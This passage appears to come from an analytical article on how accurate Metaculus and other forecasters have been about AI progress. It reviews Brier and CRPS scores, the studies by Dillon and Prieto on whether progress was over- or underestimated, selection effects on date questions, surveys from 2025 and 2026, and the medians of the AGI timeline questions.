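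Unlike the simulation for binary questions, this is a direct test against a forecaster without information, and the Community Prediction passed it easily. The bootstrap also treats questions as independent, so correlation between them would weaken the result, but the lead here is much larger. A more serious limitation is that Metaculus did not compare the Community Prediction with a stronger rule than the uniform forecast, such as extending recent trends in paper counts or top benchmark scores.

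### AI questions and other topics

In Grilo's April table, the Community Prediction scored 0.127 on 1,735 binary questions about all topics and 0.210 on the 64 about AI. The gap of 0.083 is about three of the standard errors calculated above, so it is unlikely to be luck unless the AI questions were strongly correlated. For the Metaculus Prediction the scores were 0.122 and 0.160, a gap of little more than one standard error. (With Metaculus's figure of 0.182, it would be about two.)

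Metaculus suspected that AI questions were harder but did not test this, and Grilo's results give some reason to doubt that difficulty is the whole explanation. Laplace's rule, which uses only how earlier questions in a category resolved, scored 0.248 on AI and 0.247 on all topics, so AI outcomes were about as hard to predict from past frequencies as outcomes in general. AI questions might still be harder if less evidence was available about each one. But the Metaculus Prediction scored much better using the same users' forecasts, which suggests that part of the problem was how the Community Prediction combined them.

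Extremising probably didn't make the difference, and giving more weight to users with good records is a likelier explanation. On the rough calculation above, the Community Prediction's forecasts typically had 75% confidence and were right about 71% of the time, so extremising them (pushing them further from 50%) would have made the score slightly worse. However, the gap between 71% and 75% is well within the margin of error.

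Evidence from other forecasting sites does not suggest that technology questions in general are hard. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) compared an AI system with human crowds on Metaculus and four other platforms. The crowds scored 0.114 on science and technology questions, better than their average of 0.149 across all subjects. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from single categories, and the science and technology category covers far more than AI.

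### Scores since 2023

No newer Brier score for the Community Prediction on AI questions alone appears to have been published. The closest recent figure covers all topics and comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested whether different language models make the same forecasting errors and used the Community Prediction for comparison. The Community Prediction scored 0.084 on 568 binary questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025 and had at least 20 forecasters. When Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the score rose to 0.100.

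The difference between Spiro's 0.084 and the 0.207 of 2023 doesn't show that forecasters improved, because Spiro does not state when in a question's life the forecasts were taken. Spiro may have used late forecasts, since 0.084 is close to the 0.092 that the site showed for all topics at resolution in 2023, and well below the 0.126 it showed for all times.

Metaculus's own recent studies mix AI questions with questions on politics, economics and other subjects, and mostly use Peer and head-to-head scores instead of Brier scores. According to Metaculus, the Community Prediction has an average Peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. It is therefore more accurate than nearly all individual users across the site, but the ranking does not separate out its forecasts about AI.

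## Whether forecasters expected too much or too little AI progress

The Brier score and the CRPS measure how far a forecast was from the outcome, but not in which direction. A 70% forecast for a breakthrough that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.49, and so does a 30% forecast for one that does. The scores in the 2023 analysis therefore can't show whether Metaculus users expected AI to progress faster or slower than it did. Two studies that examined direction found little overall bias on the site up to early 2023. Other groups' forecasts made since 2022 have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it.

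Metaculus left the matter to Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, who had studied it in July 2021.

### Dillon's study

Dillon collected 259 AI questions from Metaculus, of which 64 had resolved and had a clear bearing on the speed of progress. (The 2023 analysis also had 64 binary questions, by coincidence.) For each question, Dillon took the Community Prediction a quarter of the way through its lifetime, before late news could make the answer obvious.

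Of the 64 questions, 41 were binary and asked whether some development would happen by a certain date. The forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. Dillon repeated the calculation with the lower quartile of users' forecasts, the value that a quarter of the forecasts fell below. This implied about 13.7 developments and raised the chance of 11 or fewer to 25%. So a user who was moderately more sceptical than the median would have been about right.

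The average forecast on these questions was 43%, but only 27% of the developments happened. The Brier score did not reveal this gap. The Community Prediction scored 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected if its forecasts were calibrated. When events are rarer than forecast, forecasts below 50% score better than expected and forecasts above 50% score worse, and here the two effects nearly cancelled out. Forecasting 27% on every question would have scored better, at 0.196.

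Dillon called the evidence weak. Progress in AI is correlated, so one slow period could have made many questions resolve no, and the real probability of such a result is higher than 2.5%. All the binary questions had horizons of less than a year, with a median of 77 days. Dillon had earlier found that Metaculus users overestimated how often events would happen in longer-range questions, so the error may reflect a general tendency to expect events rather than a view about AI. Some misses had little to do with what AI could do. On some tasks, performance had not improved because apparently nobody had tried, and in one case a system met the technical requirements but its makers had not submitted the result to a journal, which the question required.

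Of the 16 numeric questions, eight resolved on the side of faster progress and eight on the side of slower progress, so the forecasts did not lean either way. But only two of the answers fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the questions independent, about eight should have, and the chance of two or fewer would have been about 0.2%. The two answers in the middle half were both counts of papers, which Dillon thought easier to predict by extending a trend. Users had been far too confident about the other 14.

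### Why resolved date questions look early

The remaining seven were date questions, and six of them resolved earlier than the median forecast. This is weaker evidence of faster-than-expected progress than it seems, because a date question usually resolves when the event happens, so any early sample leaves out events that come late.

Suppose that users answer ten date questions at the start of 2021, each time spreading their probability evenly over 2021 to 2030, and that these forecasts are exactly right. Each median forecast is the end of 2025. By the end of 2023, about three of the ten events will have happened, all before the median. Anyone who graded only the resolved questions would wrongly conclude that the forecasters had expected much too little progress. This bias would disappear only when the last question resolved.

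Selection also makes the forecasts look less accurate. In this example, the average CRPS would be 0.167 over all ten questions but about 0.213 over those that resolved in the first three years.

Dillon tried to correct for this by including the questions that were still open. The forecasts gave each of the 41 date questions some chance of resolving by July 2021, and Dillon compared these chances with what had happened.

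| Forecast chance of resolving by then | Date questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

The apparent evidence for fast progress no longer holds. If anything, fewer questions in the bottom row had resolved than forecasters expected, though commenters thought one more should have. Dillon had only the quartiles of each forecast, so the expected total could be between about 6 and 16, and the actual total of seven is near the low end.

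A similar selection effect applies to binary questions with a deadline, such as the Moon-landing question described earlier. It would produce too many yes answers, but Dillon found too few.

Other questions were missing because they were overdue for resolution. The writer of many of the unresolved AI questions told Dillon of a plan to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but eighteen months later this had not happened. Forty is a lot compared with the 64 that Dillon could use. If people are quicker to report a development than to confirm that nothing happened, the missing answers would mostly show slow progress, but nobody has checked this.

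Metaculus does not say how many of the 88 continuous questions in its 2023 analysis were date questions, so readers can't tell how much selection affected its CRPS results. There were probably few date questions, because many of the 88 seem to have come from a tournament where forecasters predicted quantities on fixed dates.

### The AI Progress Tournament

Prieto studied that tournament in July 2023. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the tournament's 111 questions in 2019, with prize money for forecasters, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Each question's date was set in advance, so fast progress could not make it resolve early. This removes most of the selection problem. Of the 69 questions, 45 asked about dates after Dillon's study, although Metaculus had written in May that too few questions had resolved since that study to show whether the conclusions had changed.

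Prieto took the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed and found where the result fell in the forecast, as a percentile. If a forecast gave a 90% chance to values below the result, the result fell at the 90th percentile. Prieto reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a statistical test showed no significant departure from an even spread.

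However, the even spread hid errors in opposite directions. The table below counts the results in Prieto's spreadsheet by whether they showed faster or slower progress than the median forecast.

| Subject | Questions | Faster than forecast | Slower than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 21 | 11 |
| Numbers of papers | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| Computing power | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 | 7 |

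Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. Their error on economic indicators was small enough to be due to chance. AI may have improved surprisingly quickly on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lagged. Prieto considered this explanation but doubted that all of the other measures were good indicators of AI progress. Several of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

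The counts also overstate how much independent evidence there is. The 17 questions about papers cover only six research fields over overlapping periods, so one slowdown in publishing could explain most of the 15 overestimates.

On one question, forecasters underestimated the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test of detecting objects in images. The median forecast was 57.36, and the middle half of the distribution ran only from 57.32 to 57.61, so forecasters expected almost no change from the existing record. About a month after the question closed, a new paper beat the record, and the result was 58.70. The median was only about 2% too low, but the distribution was so narrow that the result fell at the 97th percentile. Prieto noted that the jump was neither large nor unexpected given the trend of earlier years.

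The other question was how much performance a dollar would buy in the best available graphics processor, also in June 2021. The median forecast was 62.94 points per dollar and the result was 40.80, below almost the entire forecast distribution. Forecasters were badly wrong about prices rather than the technology. Prices had risen sharply because of supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

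The tournament's average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and a uniform forecast gets 0. A few questions had a large effect on the tournament's average. Four forecasts with a sharp peak of probability at or very near the result supplied half of the total score, while the two questions about graphics processors lowered the average from about 0.93 to 0.70.

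In an appendix, Prieto examined 34 resolved questions from an earlier series that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020 for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. The participants scored 1.766 on the continuous questions and showed no bias in either direction, but there were too few questions to separate benchmarks from other subjects.

### Mühlbacher's objections

Mühlbacher replied in the comments on Prieto's post that it was unfair to compare the tournament questions' scores at closing time with the site's average, because many of the questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which was unusual for Metaculus. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat. The spreadsheet shows that 32 of the 69 questions closed more than a year ahead.

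Prieto's analysis had found no relationship between the log score and the time from closing to resolution, but the estimate was imprecise. It was consistent with a change of about 0.7 per year in either direction, which is as large as the tournament's average score, so a long horizon could still explain a good part of the gap.

Mühlbacher also objected to the figure that 70% of forecasts did better than a uniform distribution. Even a perfect forecast doesn't always do so. If two fair dice are rolled, a forecaster who knows the exact odds gives totals from 5 to 9 more probability than a uniform forecast does, and gives the other totals less. The dice land on 5 to 9 only two thirds of the time, so this forecaster would beat the uniform distribution less often than the Metaculus users did. Prieto answered that forecasters should be compared with a better baseline when one exists, as it does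 for dice, but had assumed that a uniform distribution was the best one available for these questions.

Mühlbacher asked how likely the bias on benchmarks was to appear again in a new set of questions, which matters most to anyone using Metaculus. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks so far, but expected forecasters to have learned from this. Prieto put less weight on the other subjects, which had fewer questions and, for computing, a temporary price spike.

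On 8 August 2023, Mühlbacher announced a new Metaculus question on how far the Community Prediction would continue to underestimate progress on benchmarks. An answer of 0.5 would mean no bias, and a higher answer would mean forecasts had again been too low. It is not clear how the question resolved, and therefore whether the bias continued on Metaculus.

### Newer forecasts from outside Metaculus

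The more recent evidence comes from other groups of forecasters. It can show how hard AI progress was to foresee, but not how accurate the Community Prediction was.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reviewed forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in the subjects and others superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than expected on MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge, and on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Across these four results, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes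 an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than the machines did, so general pessimism about technology cannot explain their error on AI. There are only four AI results, and all of them concern benchmarks or a competition. Prieto had also found that Metaculus users underestimated this kind of progress.

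A survey about 2025 had a different result for benchmarks. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and its newsletter, and the research group Epoch AI analysed their answers. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were hardly typical of the public and may not be typical of Metaculus users.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
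|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

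The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but expected only about half the revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the correct figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculated that the outdated figure explains only part of the error. Tripling was at the high end of the growth rates that many respondents assumed, and tripling the correct figure still gives only $19.2 billion.

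One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the pattern in the Metaculus tournament. But the tournament's economic questions were mostly about share prices and broad industry statistics, and a 2022 stock market slump made some of those forecasts look worse.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more recent forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054.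 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026.

Selection also affects this comparison. When a quantity is rising, a forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low before the year ends, but not too high. A review in October will therefore find the underestimates first. Selection can't account for misses as large as the one in mathematics, and Todd also lists forecasts that held up, such as the common expectation that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

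Some forecasters did expect too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. But even this scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion.

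### The two AGI questions

Neither of Metaculus's two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive had resolved by mid-2026. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has a lower standard than the other question, which is about "general AI". According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, to meet the lower standard a single system must, among other things, solve the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam from images and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

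| Question | Median in late October 2025 | Median in mid-2026 | Middle half of the forecast in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | October 2027 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | June 2033 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The mid-2026 figures come from Metaculus. In less than a year, the median for general AI moved forward by about two and a half years, while the median for weakly general AI barely changed.

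Earlier forecasts on the weaker question varied much more. The median was 2050 in early 2020, and The Decoder later reported a median of January 2026. The question had not resolved by the end of that month, but this alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because a median leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later. If the question resolves in 2027, as users expected in mid-2026, the early 2020 median will have been more than twenty years too late and the later one more than a year too early.
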